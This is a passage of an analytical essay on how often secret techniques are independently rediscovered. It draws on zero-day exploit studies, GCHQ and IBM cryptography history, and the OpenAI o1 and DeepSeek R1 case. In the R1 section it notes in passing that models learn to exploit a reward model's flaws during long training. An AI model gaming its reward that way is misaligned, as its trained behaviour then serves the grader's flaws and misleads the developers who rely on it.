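Another method estimates the total number of techniques from the overlap between two lists, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one laboratory has disclosed 40 techniques and another 30, with 12 in common. The second list contains 12 of the 40 on the first, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all techniques, there are 30/0.3 = 100 in total. The two lists together cover 58, so 42 would be on neither list.

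The calculation works only if being on one list makes a technique no more likely to be on the other. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will tend to have the same ideas, so their lists will overlap more and fewer techniques will appear to be missing. If the overlap rises from 12 to 24, for example, the estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two lists then cover 46 techniques between them, so only 4 appear to be missing.

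The overlap can be too large, and the estimate too low, even if the laboratories have no contact with each other. In an example with 50 easy techniques and 50 hard ones, the first laboratory discloses 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 40 in total. The second discloses 50% and 10%, or 30 in total. If they act independently within each group, they have on average 17.5 easy techniques and 0.5 hard ones in common. The estimated total is then 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67, when the true total is 100. Most of the techniques left out of the estimate are hard ones.

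Other habits reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. A laboratory may not bother to announce a technique that a competitor has already published. Laboratories may also specialise. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientists on opposing sides largely lost access to each other's journals. The titles of their papers grew steadily less alike until the war ended. If the lists from two such groups overlap little, the groups could have been working on different things, rather than both missing most of what there was to find.

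Copying and common training seem likely to matter more for the large AI laboratories, which would make the estimate too low. Adding more laboratories does not solve the problem, because a technique that every laboratory refuses to publish will be missing from every list. Bunge and Fitzpatrick also found no clearly best method for data from several observers, since one of the main candidates did better than its rival in some simulations and worse in others.

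### Lags that have not ended

Some people measure the time between the first and second discovery of a technique instead of counting techniques. The average will be too short if it includes only techniques that have already been found twice. Suppose competitors take five years on average to find a technique, with the same chance of success every month. About a third of techniques will have a second finder within two years, and the average lag among those will be 0.93 years.

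A short lag found this way is almost no evidence that competitors are fast:

| True average lag | Average among pairs completed within two years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 years |
| 5 years | 0.93 years |
| 20 years | 0.98 years |

If the chance of success is constant, the average lag among completed pairs cannot exceed half the length of the window. This is a serious problem for AI because many of the methods of interest are recent. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, so by late 2026 nobody could have observed a lag much longer than two years for a technique first used in that model.

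Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends before all the patients have recovered. They count the remaining patients as still waiting rather than dropping them. Of 100 techniques followed for two years, about 33 will be rediscovered, after an average of 0.93 years, and 67 will still be waiting. The total waiting time is 33 × 0.93 + 67 × 2, or about 165 years. Dividing by the 33 rediscoveries gives the correct average wait of five years.

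This correction removes the error caused by stopping early but not the error caused by secrecy, because it works only for techniques that the researcher knows about. Suppose 50 of the 67 are withheld techniques that outsiders have never heard of. The known waiting time then falls to about 65 years, and the estimated average lag falls to two years.

Several studies of academic papers suggest that a researcher has roughly a 2–3% chance of being beaten to publication on a given project. Clancy extrapolates from this to a longer period. If a project takes a year and the chance stays constant, an abandoned idea has a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished 20 years later. Clancy notes that the chance may rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other questions. The 2–3% figure is also an average, and the chance varies widely between ideas.

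Lags can be very long when researchers cannot easily read each other's work. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Diaconis had asked everyone in America he thought might know the answer, but Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. A study limited to pairs completed within two years would have excluded this case.

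### Worst-case bounds

One can bound the true rediscovery rate without guessing what the missing techniques are like. In the example where the apparent rate was 73%, outsiders saw 48 of 100 techniques, and 35 of those were multiples. The true rate is 35% if none of the missing 52 had a second finder, and (35 + 52)/100 = 87% if all of them did.

Even this wide range assumes that 52 techniques are missing. With 10 missing, the range would be 60% to 78%, and with 500 it would be 6% to 98%. The upper limit also assumes that the 13 recorded singletons each had only one finder. If all 13 might have had second finders who never published, the rate could be as high as 100%.

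The range narrows if we assume that companies tend to publish what their competitors are about to find. The missing techniques should then be less likely than the recorded ones to have been found independently by someone else, which would lower the upper limit from 87% to 73%. But the assumption fails if the valuable techniques that companies keep secret are easy to find.

The range is 52 percentage points wide because 52% of the techniques are missing. Collecting more published examples narrows it only if they make up a larger share of the total. A small random sample of the missing techniques would help far more. Suppose an auditor examined 20 of the 52 at random and found that none had a second finder. If six or more of the 52 had one, the chance of drawing 20 without any would be below 5%, so the plausible range for the true rate would shrink from 35–87% to about 35–40%.

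## Private archives opened to outsiders: software flaws and cryptography

Software security has something close to a random sample of discoveries kept secret. Two 2017 studies measured how often software flaws are rediscovered, one using a private group's stock of flaws, many of them unknown outside the group, and the other using public records. Outsiders seemed to find about 6% of the private stock each year, while 15–20% of the publicly recorded flaws had a second finder within a year. Most of this gap comes from how the two studies counted, though it is in the direction one would expect if public records overstate rediscovery.

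### Why people keep software flaws secret

Some programming mistakes let an outsider take control of the computer that runs the program. Such a mistake is called a zero-day vulnerability until a public fix exists. The name refers to the number of days the software's maker has known about the flaw. An exploit is code that uses one or more such flaws.

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it so that the maker repairs it, keep it secret and use it, or sell it. Intelligence agencies use secret flaws to get into their targets' computers, and security testers use them to check a client's defences. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), cites people in the trade who said that most exploits on the government market sell for $50,000–$100,000. Bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, averaged a few hundred dollars per flaw, though a bounty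 hunter doesn't have to supply a working exploit.

A government that keeps a software flaw secret leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. Secrecy is dangerous and gains little if rivals are likely to find the flaw soon, but if they are unlikely to, disclosure gives up a useful tool for a small improvement in security. American officials weigh these risks and benefits in a formal review, but until 2017 they had little public data on how often two parties find the same flaw.

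### A private stock of 207 exploits

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection roughly indicates what a skilled intelligence agency might hold. The records exclude another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

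For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart looked for signs that someone else had since made the flaw public in a security patch, mailing list, blog or book. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who mentioned it had not realised it was a security problem.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public through someone else. A quarter last no more than 1.5 years, half last no more than about five, and a quarter last more than 9.5. These estimates use 127 exploits with a known discovery date that either were still secret or had become public through someone else. Ablon and Bogart included the secret ones by treating their lifetimes as unfinished.

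The average is less certain than the median because it depends on what happens to flaws after the records end. Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant rate of 0.145 outside discoveries per flaw per year, which gives an average life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years. Only 17 of the 127 exploits were still secret and under observation after seven years, so there is little evidence about whether the rate stays constant that long.

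About 40% of the exploits became public over the 14 years. The study lists 75 of the 207 (36%) as becoming public through a patch or a public mention by someone else. Adding the eight that BUSBY itself disclosed gives 40%, so the published figure may slightly overstate rediscovery.

Ablon and Bogart also tested whether the type of flaw, the operating system, the type of exploit or the public availability of the source code predicted how long an exploit would last. None was a statistically significant predictor, though the groups were small. Even specialists with 14 years of records could not identify which of their secrets would be short-lived. A company that wants to publish only the techniques others are about to find faces a similar problem.

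### What the 5.7% figure measures

The study's best-known result is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of flaws within a year. The chance that someone else would find a newly discovered flaw within a year was much higher in BUSBY's records, although people often take the 5.7% figure to be that chance.

Ablon and Bogart got the 5.7% by dividing the 14 years into one-year periods. They calculated what share of the stock became public in each period, then removed those flaws before starting the next. The median share was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. The yearly figure is useful to an agency that clears out its stock once a year, but the stock includes flaws that have already stayed secret for many years.

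A table in the study's appendix follows the 127 dated exploits from the day BUSBY found each flaw:

| Year after BUSBY's discovery | Secret and under observation at the start | Became public during the year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 26 | 20% |
| 2 | 96 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 79 | 8 | 10% |
| 4 | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 12% |

Ablon and Bogart estimated the first-year loss at 21%, nearly four times the headline figure, after adjusting for exploits whose records ended partway through the year.

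Most of the difference comes from the composition of the stock. After the first year, outsiders found roughly 10% of the remaining dated flaws per year. But in a typical year, about 40% of the whole stock was flaws in abandoned software, flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code, and flaws of uncertain status. Finding 10% of the other 60% reduced the whole stock by about 6% per year.

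The 21% figure is also biased, because the 127 exploits exclude those same groups. Outsiders disclosed at least 26 of the full 207 within a year, so the share for the whole set is at least 13%. The missing 20 to 30 sensitive exploits also affect the estimate, because a group is more likely to withhold a flaw that still works. If 30 of them belonged with the 127 and had all stayed secret for a year, the first-year share would be 26 out of 157, or about 17%.

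The drop from 20% to 10% after the first year is consistent with some flaws being easier to find than others, since the easy ones would be found first, leaving the hard ones. The drop could also be partly due to chance, and Ablon and Bogart considered the rate roughly constant given the small numbers. If the drop is real, a secret that has lasted a year is safer than a new one, and a laboratory that judged by its older secrets would overestimate how long its new ones will last.

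### The public records and their revision

The other study, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covered more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, a July 2017 summary of the findings by Herr and Schneier, reports that at least two parties had independently discovered 15–20% of the flaws within a year.

The security blog CyberSecPolitics soon challenged the result. Its author said that practitioners would accept RAND's figure of about 5% a year but would suspect bad data behind a figure of 20% (CyberSecPolitics, 2017), so he checked the data himself. The study had counted a Chrome record as a rediscovery if Google's staff had merged it with another record or marked it as a duplicate. According to CyberSecPolitics' *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017), these merges didn't indicate rediscovery,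 and the great majority of the study's 468 Chrome cases were false positives.

*What You See Is What You Get*, the study team's reply in Lawfare, accepts part of this criticism and explains that Google's automated testing system had generated many of the duplicates. The team checked the Chrome records by hand, limited them to versions released to the general public, and counted a duplicate only when two different parties had reported the flaw.

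The October 2017 revision of *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris) covers 2,679 flaws and reports an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%, so the 15–20% that people still quote is out of date. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% (2 of 57 flaws) for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The revised version omits an earlier calculation that applied the paper's rates to the National Security Agency's stock of flaws, because nobody outside the government knows how those flaws differ from public ones.

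The definition of a duplicate has a large effect on the measured rate. For Chrome, an earlier study cited by Herr and colleagues found 4.6%, the original Harvard data gave 13.8%, and the revised data gave 10.8%, although the periods and selection rules also differed.

Even the revised records cover only part of the process. Once a fix is public, hardly anyone has a reason to report the same flaw again, just as with a published technique. The study therefore counts a second finder only if that person reports the flaw between the first report and the fix, a period that can be as short as a week for some open-source projects. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, which may reflect how quickly Google repairs flaws more than how quickly people find them.

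Records can also omit rediscoveries. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one of them, so the count omits one of the best-known cases of simultaneous discovery in computing.

There are also errors in the other direction. Some bounty hunters report the same flaw under several names, and some second finders may have followed a hint. If a well-known researcher publishes several flaws in one program, others will look there, and their findings will not be fully independent.

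### How much of the gap selection explains

| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a private stock that becomes public in a typical year | Ablon and Bogart | 5.8% |
| Share of dated private flaws that outsiders disclose within a year of discovery | Ablon and Bogart | 21% |
| The same, as a minimum share of all 207 | Ablon and Bogart | 13% |
| Share of publicly reported flaws with a second finder, July version | Herr and Schneier | 15–20% |
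| The same, October version | Herr and colleagues | 12.7% |

The headline rediscovery rates, 5.8% for private flaws and 15–20% for public ones, seem to show that public records exaggerate rediscovery about threefold. Correcting the Chrome data reduces the ratio to about two. Counting both rates from the day of discovery removes the gap and may reverse it, since the first-year rate is then 13–21% for the private flaws and 12.7% for the public ones.

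Selection may still have had an effect. The public rate would probably be higher if fixes didn't cut the observation short, and that error could be hiding a real difference. A comparison over shorter periods gives some support to this. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. If BUSBY's first-year losses were spread evenly over the year, outsiders would have disclosed about 5% of its flaws in the first three months. On this comparison, people find the publicly reported flaws again sooner.

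But the two studies also date the second discovery differently. The Harvard study uses the date the second finder reports the flaw to the software's maker, and RAND uses the date the flaw becomes public. Flashpoint, a firm that compiles vulnerability data, pointed out that RAND probably did not know when the second finder found the flaw. If the maker takes two months to prepare a fix, a flaw that someone else finds in the second month will not become public until the fourth. Delays of this length could account for most of the difference from Chrome, but only a small part of the difference from Android.

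Data from a single source give better evidence of selection. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, gave Herr and colleagues its rediscovery rates by severity. People had rediscovered 16.9% of the flaws in the most serious of its five tiers, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two. The same company collected all the reports, so differences in method are less of a problem. A record containing mostly second- and third-tier flaws would overstate the rate for the most serious ones by more than half. The flaws that an attacker would most want to keep seem to be the ones that others find less often, although these figures don't show that serious flaws are always harder to find.

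Flashpoint used a similar argument to explain RAND's low figure of 5.7%. It expected BUSBY's exploits to use more complex flaws than those in most bounty programmes, and such flaws take more skill to find. Flashpoint still thought 5.7% looked far too low, while CyberSecPolitics thought it matched every researcher's experience. Both could be right about the flaws they usually see.

RAND's figures also miss any discovery that a second party kept secret. Ablon told CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that the comparison covered only the overlap between the private stock and publicly disclosed flaws. BUSBY's stock still contained 66 flaws classed as living. If other secret holders had all 66, the share found by somebody else would be 141 out of 207, or 68%, instead of 36%. Nothing in the study suggests that the true share is near 68%. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that others independently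 found its flaws less than once a year, but the team might not learn of a second finder who kept quiet.

Those silent finders matter most to a government. Clary (2017) noted in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the public overlap could also overestimate the threat, because foreign agencies may search different software from the Americans. Clary added that the study doesn't cover theft, which had recently exposed American hacking tools. Herr and colleagues looked at one of these leaks, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released National Security Agency tools. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already found and used one, and the software's maker had fixed it. That 20% rate comes from only five flaws, which the thieves had chosen.

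Both studies date from before AI systems could search large programs for flaws by themselves. If many people now run similar models on the same code, I expect them to find the same flaws more often, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for today.

### Public-key cryptography

Government cryptographers have kept techniques secret as well as flaws. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report of January 1970 that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could give everyone a key for encrypting messages and keep secret the information needed to decrypt them. Ellis later wrote that he got the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report, which described how the receiver of a phone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards.

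For more than three years, neither Ellis nor anyone else at GCHQ had a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, heard about the problem in 1973 and reportedly solved it in an evening. His method relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. His colleague Malcolm Williamson described another method in January 1974, and in August 1976 wrote up a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key over an open line.

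Meanwhile, researchers outside government made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

| Discovery | Internal report at GCHQ | Publication by others | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
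| Method based on factoring (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last lead is 2 years and 10 months if counted from Williamson's related method of January 1974. The first lead is slightly overstated, because Diffie and Hellman had circulated some of their ideas earlier in 1976. The length of the lead depends heavily on what counts as the technique. GCHQ was almost seven years ahead on the idea, but only about half that far ahead on a method that would make it work.

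GCHQ confirmed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis's death and about 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Ellis had explained the secrecy in a 1987 history of the work: most scientists gain by publishing first, whereas cryptographers gain most by limiting what their adversaries know. Many academics who leave a finding unpublished later enter the record by claiming priority, but this did not apply to Ellis.

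A lead has value only if its holder uses it. GCHQ apparently made no operational use of public-key cryptography in the 1970s, partly because the calculations were too slow for the equipment of the time. Treating the years when it alone knew the technique as the benefit of secrecy would therefore overstate that benefit.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, IBM researchers designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted and banks used for decades. By 1974 they had discovered a powerful attack on ciphers of this type, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept the technique secret but did use it. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If some differences in the output appear more often than chance would predict, they reveal information about the key.

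IBM's team chose the internal tables of DES to resist the attack, but did not explain the choice. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, wrote in IBM's research journal that IBM had stayed silent after discussions with the National Security Agency. It had concluded that publishing the design criteria would reveal the attack, which also worked against many other ciphers.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented differential cryptanalysis publicly in 1990, about 16 years after IBM discovered it. Coppersmith's article confirmed IBM's lead four years later. The National Security Agency seems to have already known about the attack when IBM found it, which would make the discovery a hidden multiple.

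The tables themselves were public from 1975. Academic cryptographers studied them closely, and some suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in them, but for 15 years they did not work out the secret IBM had used to design them. Once Biham and Shamir had the attack, they saw that DES resisted it unusually well and that small changes to the tables would have made the cipher much weaker.

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which works better against DES than the attack its designers had kept secret. The cipher's tables offer no special protection against linear cryptanalysis, so the designers had probably not thought of it.

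These leads, which range from 3 months to 16 years, cannot be treated as typical of cryptographic secrets. In both cases the holders spoke only after others had made the same discovery, when confirming it could do little harm. Holders still have reason to protect a technique that no outsider has found. Late disclosures therefore leave out the longest leads, as does any average that includes only completed pairs. They may also leave out short leads, because people don't write histories of secrets that lasted only six weeks.

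### What carries over to AI

Far more people work on AI today than worked on unclassified cryptography in the early 1970s, so a 16-year lead seems very unlikely for an important AI technique. But the number of searchers matters only relative to how much there is to find. Thousands of people look for software flaws, and half of BUSBY's still lasted about five years, perhaps because programs contain so many that two people seldom find the same one. AI laboratories put many of their researchers on the same few problems, such as making models reason better or cutting the cost of training. I expect leads on techniques that solve those problems to be shorter than BUSBY's. BUSBY's experience may be a better guide to how long a laboratory could keep a lead on a detail of data preparation that few people would think to examine.

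Staff mobility also makes AI secrets shorter-lived. AI researchers often move between rival companies, whereas Ellis, Cocks and Williamson were bound by the Official Secrets Act and could not take their methods to a competitor. IBM's case is somewhat closer to AI because a private company kept the secret, but only a small team knew it and a government agency wanted it kept. BUSBY's records offer a little evidence that secrets acquired from outsiders may not last. Seven of the nine exploits it bought from outside researchers became public, on average within a year and a half.

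Some secrets are more exposed by use than others. An exploit has to run on the target's computer, where a defender may detect it. None of the researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart believed that a customer's use had given away one of their flaws, although customers don't tell them how they use what they buy. A training method can stay on the company's own servers, which exposes it less than DES exposed IBM's tables. A company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is in a position more like IBM's, because outsiders can examine every parameter and may still not know what procedure produced it.

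But they do learn what the model can do, and that can be enough to direct a search. Experienced exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that a mere hint of a flaw in a particular piece of code would let them find it. Cryptographers who studied DES had no such hint, because nothing about the working cipher suggested that a new kind of attack existed. A technique that produces a striking new ability is more like the hinted-at flaw, while one that only makes training cheaper is more like IBM's attack.

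RAND's method of comparing a private list of discoveries with later publications would work less well for AI, because it only detects rediscoveries that are made public. Software makers pay people to report flaws and credit them by name. An AI company that independently finds a competitor's training method has no bounty to collect, so checking one laboratory's private list this way would miss many more rediscoveries than RAND missed.

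An AI laboratory whose secret lasts 18 months also loses less when it is disclosed than an exploit seller whose secret lasts as long. The laboratory can keep using its technique after someone else publishes it, and loses only the advantage of being the only one to use it. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, everyone who kept it secret can no longer exploit it on computers that install the fix.

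## Techniques AI companies disclosed after using them privately

No AI company has opened its files to outsiders as BUSBY did, but companies sometimes describe a technique after using it privately for a while. These disclosures can add a discoverer or a date missing from the published record. The most discussed case is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which DeepSeek matched about four months after OpenAI previewed it. That interval shows how fast a strong competitor can follow a product it has seen, but it is much weaker evidence of how long OpenAI could have kept the method secret.

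### The dates an outsider needs

To work out what secrecy achieved, an outsider needs to know when the company first used the technique, when someone else first published the same idea, when the company disclosed it, and whether any rival already had it. Suppose a company starts using a method in January 2022, a university group publishes it in January 2024, and the company reveals in June 2024 that it had the method all along. The discovery would have looked like a singleton, made only by the university group, until the company's disclosure showed that it was a multiple and that the company had a two-year lead over the group.

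If the company instead describes the method in January 2023, before anyone else publishes, it ends its own lead. Outsiders can then tell that the lead would have lasted at least twelve months, but not how much longer. Anyone averaging such leads should treat the twelve months as a minimum, as Ablon and Bogart did with the lifetimes of exploits that were still secret.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a rival had already discovered the technique independently and kept it secret, because the rival may never say so.

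### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

A language model usually does better on a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can teach a model to do this by training it to imitate worked solutions. They can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write out the reasoning. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones.

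The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this worked for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of the model DeepSeek released. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded it only for correct answers and for following a required format.

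DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem (16 in this case), and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then gives each answer a score, called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. A single correct answer among 16 would score 3.9, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

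PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO instead compares the model's answers with each other, which saves memory and computing power.

### How far ahead OpenAI was

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024 and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI could use o1 until OpenAI previewed it on 12 September. If GRPO were the technique behind reasoning models, DeepSeek would have been seven months ahead in public.

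But GRPO is only one component, and it can be replaced. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO did nearly as well as GRPO, so a laboratory without GRPO could probably have trained a similar model at a higher cost. R1-Zero also rewarded answers differently from the 2024 work, which used 144,000 prompts and a trained reward model (a second model that grades answers), according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). For R1-Zero, DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules, because models learn to exploit a reward model's flaws during long training. DeepSeek also started from a base model with 671 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and let each answer run to tens of thousands of tokens, or word fragments.

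The broader idea predates both companies' models. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trains a model on its own chains of thought, keeping only those that reach correct answers. The release of o1 added public evidence that reinforcement learning on chains of thought keeps improving results at large scale. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed accuracy rising steadily with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

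OpenAI has not given a date for its first private use of the method. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from shortly after the preview, Brown described years of earlier research, much of which had failed. Lightman recalled that a model trained with the new method beat all the team's specialised mathematics systems and began to find and correct its own mistakes. Neither said when this happened. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve some mathematical problems, but outsiders don't know whether it used o1's method.

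OpenAI's apparent lead therefore depends on which events one compares:

| OpenAI's date | DeepSeek's date | OpenAI's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| o1 preview, September 2024 | GRPO paper, February 2024 | −7 months |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | Preview of a smaller reasoning model, R1-Lite, November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | R1 and its paper, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Press reports on Q*, November 2023 | R1 and its paper, January 2025 | 14 months |

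The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is counted from the day OpenAI disclosed that its method existed, so it leaves out whatever lead OpenAI had before then. People who cite the two models as a case of parallel discovery usually have this gap in mind.

### What the release told competitors

OpenAI told competitors a good deal when it announced o1, though it did not publish a training recipe. It attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning and included the two scaling results. It also published several complete chains of thought, in which readers could see the model reconsider a step and try another. OpenAI hid the raw chains from ordinary users, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Brown told Sequoia Capital that hiding them was not a contentious decision, and compared it to not sharing a model's weights.

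The preview also let anyone with access test how well the approach worked. A research manager who had heard rumours about Q* could not know whether the project deserved fifty people and thousands of chips. After 12 September, the manager could test o1 on problems that earlier models had failed. Brown said the team had wondered whether people would grasp what the scaling result meant, and that he was surprised by how many did.

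Several companies then released reasoning models in quick succession. Alibaba previewed QwQ about a week after DeepSeek's R1-Lite, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, described its Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, the same week DeepSeek released R1. All three had seen the first company's product, so a list that recorded four companies finding the same method within about four months would overstate how often laboratories find such methods without help.

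The four months best approximate *A* in the formula for the gain from secrecy, min(*R*, *D*) − *A*, where *A* is the time a rival needs to adopt a disclosed technique. They may overstate *A* for a published method, since DeepSeek had to work out the details itself. They don't measure *R*, the time DeepSeek would have needed to find the technique alone, because the release came before it had done so.

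*R* may still have been short. At least eight of the GRPO paper's eleven authors were among R1's 18 core contributors, so DeepSeek already had a team working on reinforcement learning for mathematics. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, two of them, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, demonstrated that rewarding only correct outcomes leads a model to produce long chains of thought. The paper does not date that result. If it came before o1's release on 12 September 2024, OpenAI and DeepSeek discovered at least this central idea independently; otherwise, the release may have prompted it.

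The speed of DeepSeek's work does not show whether it began before or after seeing o1. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and the further training for R1 took about 80 hours, less than 12 days in total. DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model must have taken longer. But a company that already had a strong base model and working software for reinforcement learning could have begun after seeing o1 and still finished by January.

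### Conflicting accounts of what rivals knew

After DeepSeek published a detailed account of its method, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote on X on 28 January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found while developing o1. His post confirmed that OpenAI's unpublished method overlapped with DeepSeek's.

Chen's statement is better evidence that the two companies' methods overlapped than that DeepSeek worked independently. He knew OpenAI's method and could compare it with DeepSeek's paper, but he based the claim of independence on that paper, which does not show when DeepSeek had each idea or what prompted it. He also wrote "some", so parts of OpenAI's method may have no counterpart in R1. His concession that the work was independent still carries some weight because it did not help OpenAI, which was complaining at the time that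 Chinese companies copied its models.

A second-hand account, relayed from a single unnamed source, suggests that most rivals were further behind. According to this account, OpenAI's staff believed when they released o1 that other leading AI companies had already worked out similar methods, when in fact those companies were well behind. OpenAI had been holding the improvements for some time, and secrecy had worked surprisingly well despite press reports and rumours, so the release helped competitors more than OpenAI had expected. The person who relayed the account thought that competitors had not tried hard to copy the work earlier because they were unsure how much it mattered.

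If that is true, OpenAI wrongly assumed that others were about to find its method anyway, and so gave up a lead it could have kept for longer. The argument from parallel discovery encourages this mistake. The account also includes a less certain report of a second such case, at either OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Chen's statement and the second-hand account can both be true. Chen was writing about DeepSeek, while the unnamed source was describing "other top AI companies", which in late 2024 may have meant OpenAI's large American rivals. DeepSeek could have been close while the others were not. DeepSeek could also have worked out the core ideas after o1 had shown that they were worth looking for. Even if that counts as independent discovery, it would not show that secrecy was useless before o1's release.

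The interview only partly fits the second-hand account. Brown's surprise at how many people understood the scaling result suggests he did not think the idea was already common knowledge, though he may have been thinking of the public rather than competing laboratories. When people online began asking chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", the team feared that someone had leaked the project's code name, Strawberry. As far as the team knows, it was a coincidence.

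### The accusation of copying

OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this. OpenAI said that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distill American models, but declined to give details of its evidence about DeepSeek.

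DeepSeek's experiments show why a company would want a competitor's chains of thought. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47% of the 2024 AIME problems, while a model of the same size trained on about 800,000 examples generated with R1 solved 72.6%. If OpenAI had shown o1's raw chains of thought, competitors could have collected similar examples. Nolan points out that the step-by-step answers o1 did show might have been enough to help train a rival.

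DeepSeek denies having done this. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of that training. It gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, before o1 was public. If that date is right, the base model cannot have picked up o1's answers from the web. DeepSeek says the reasoning examples it used for R1 came from R1-Zero and later versions of its own model, with some rewriting by human annotators and by V3, another DeepSeek model.

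DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can fully check its denial. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes two researchers who found it credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, could not rule out copying, but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method did not need copying.

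Replication shows that DeepSeek could have built R1 without OpenAI's outputs, but not that it did. The dispute is also more about data than ideas. A company that invents a training method may still copy a competitor's examples to save time, and one that generates all its own examples may have learned the method from a competitor's announcement. Clearing DeepSeek of distillation would not show that it discovered R1's training method independently.

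R1's publication had a similar effect on later researchers. Sun thought that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models up to that point in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Some of the groups that did this work would probably have found the method without R1, but nobody can now tell which.

### Other late disclosures

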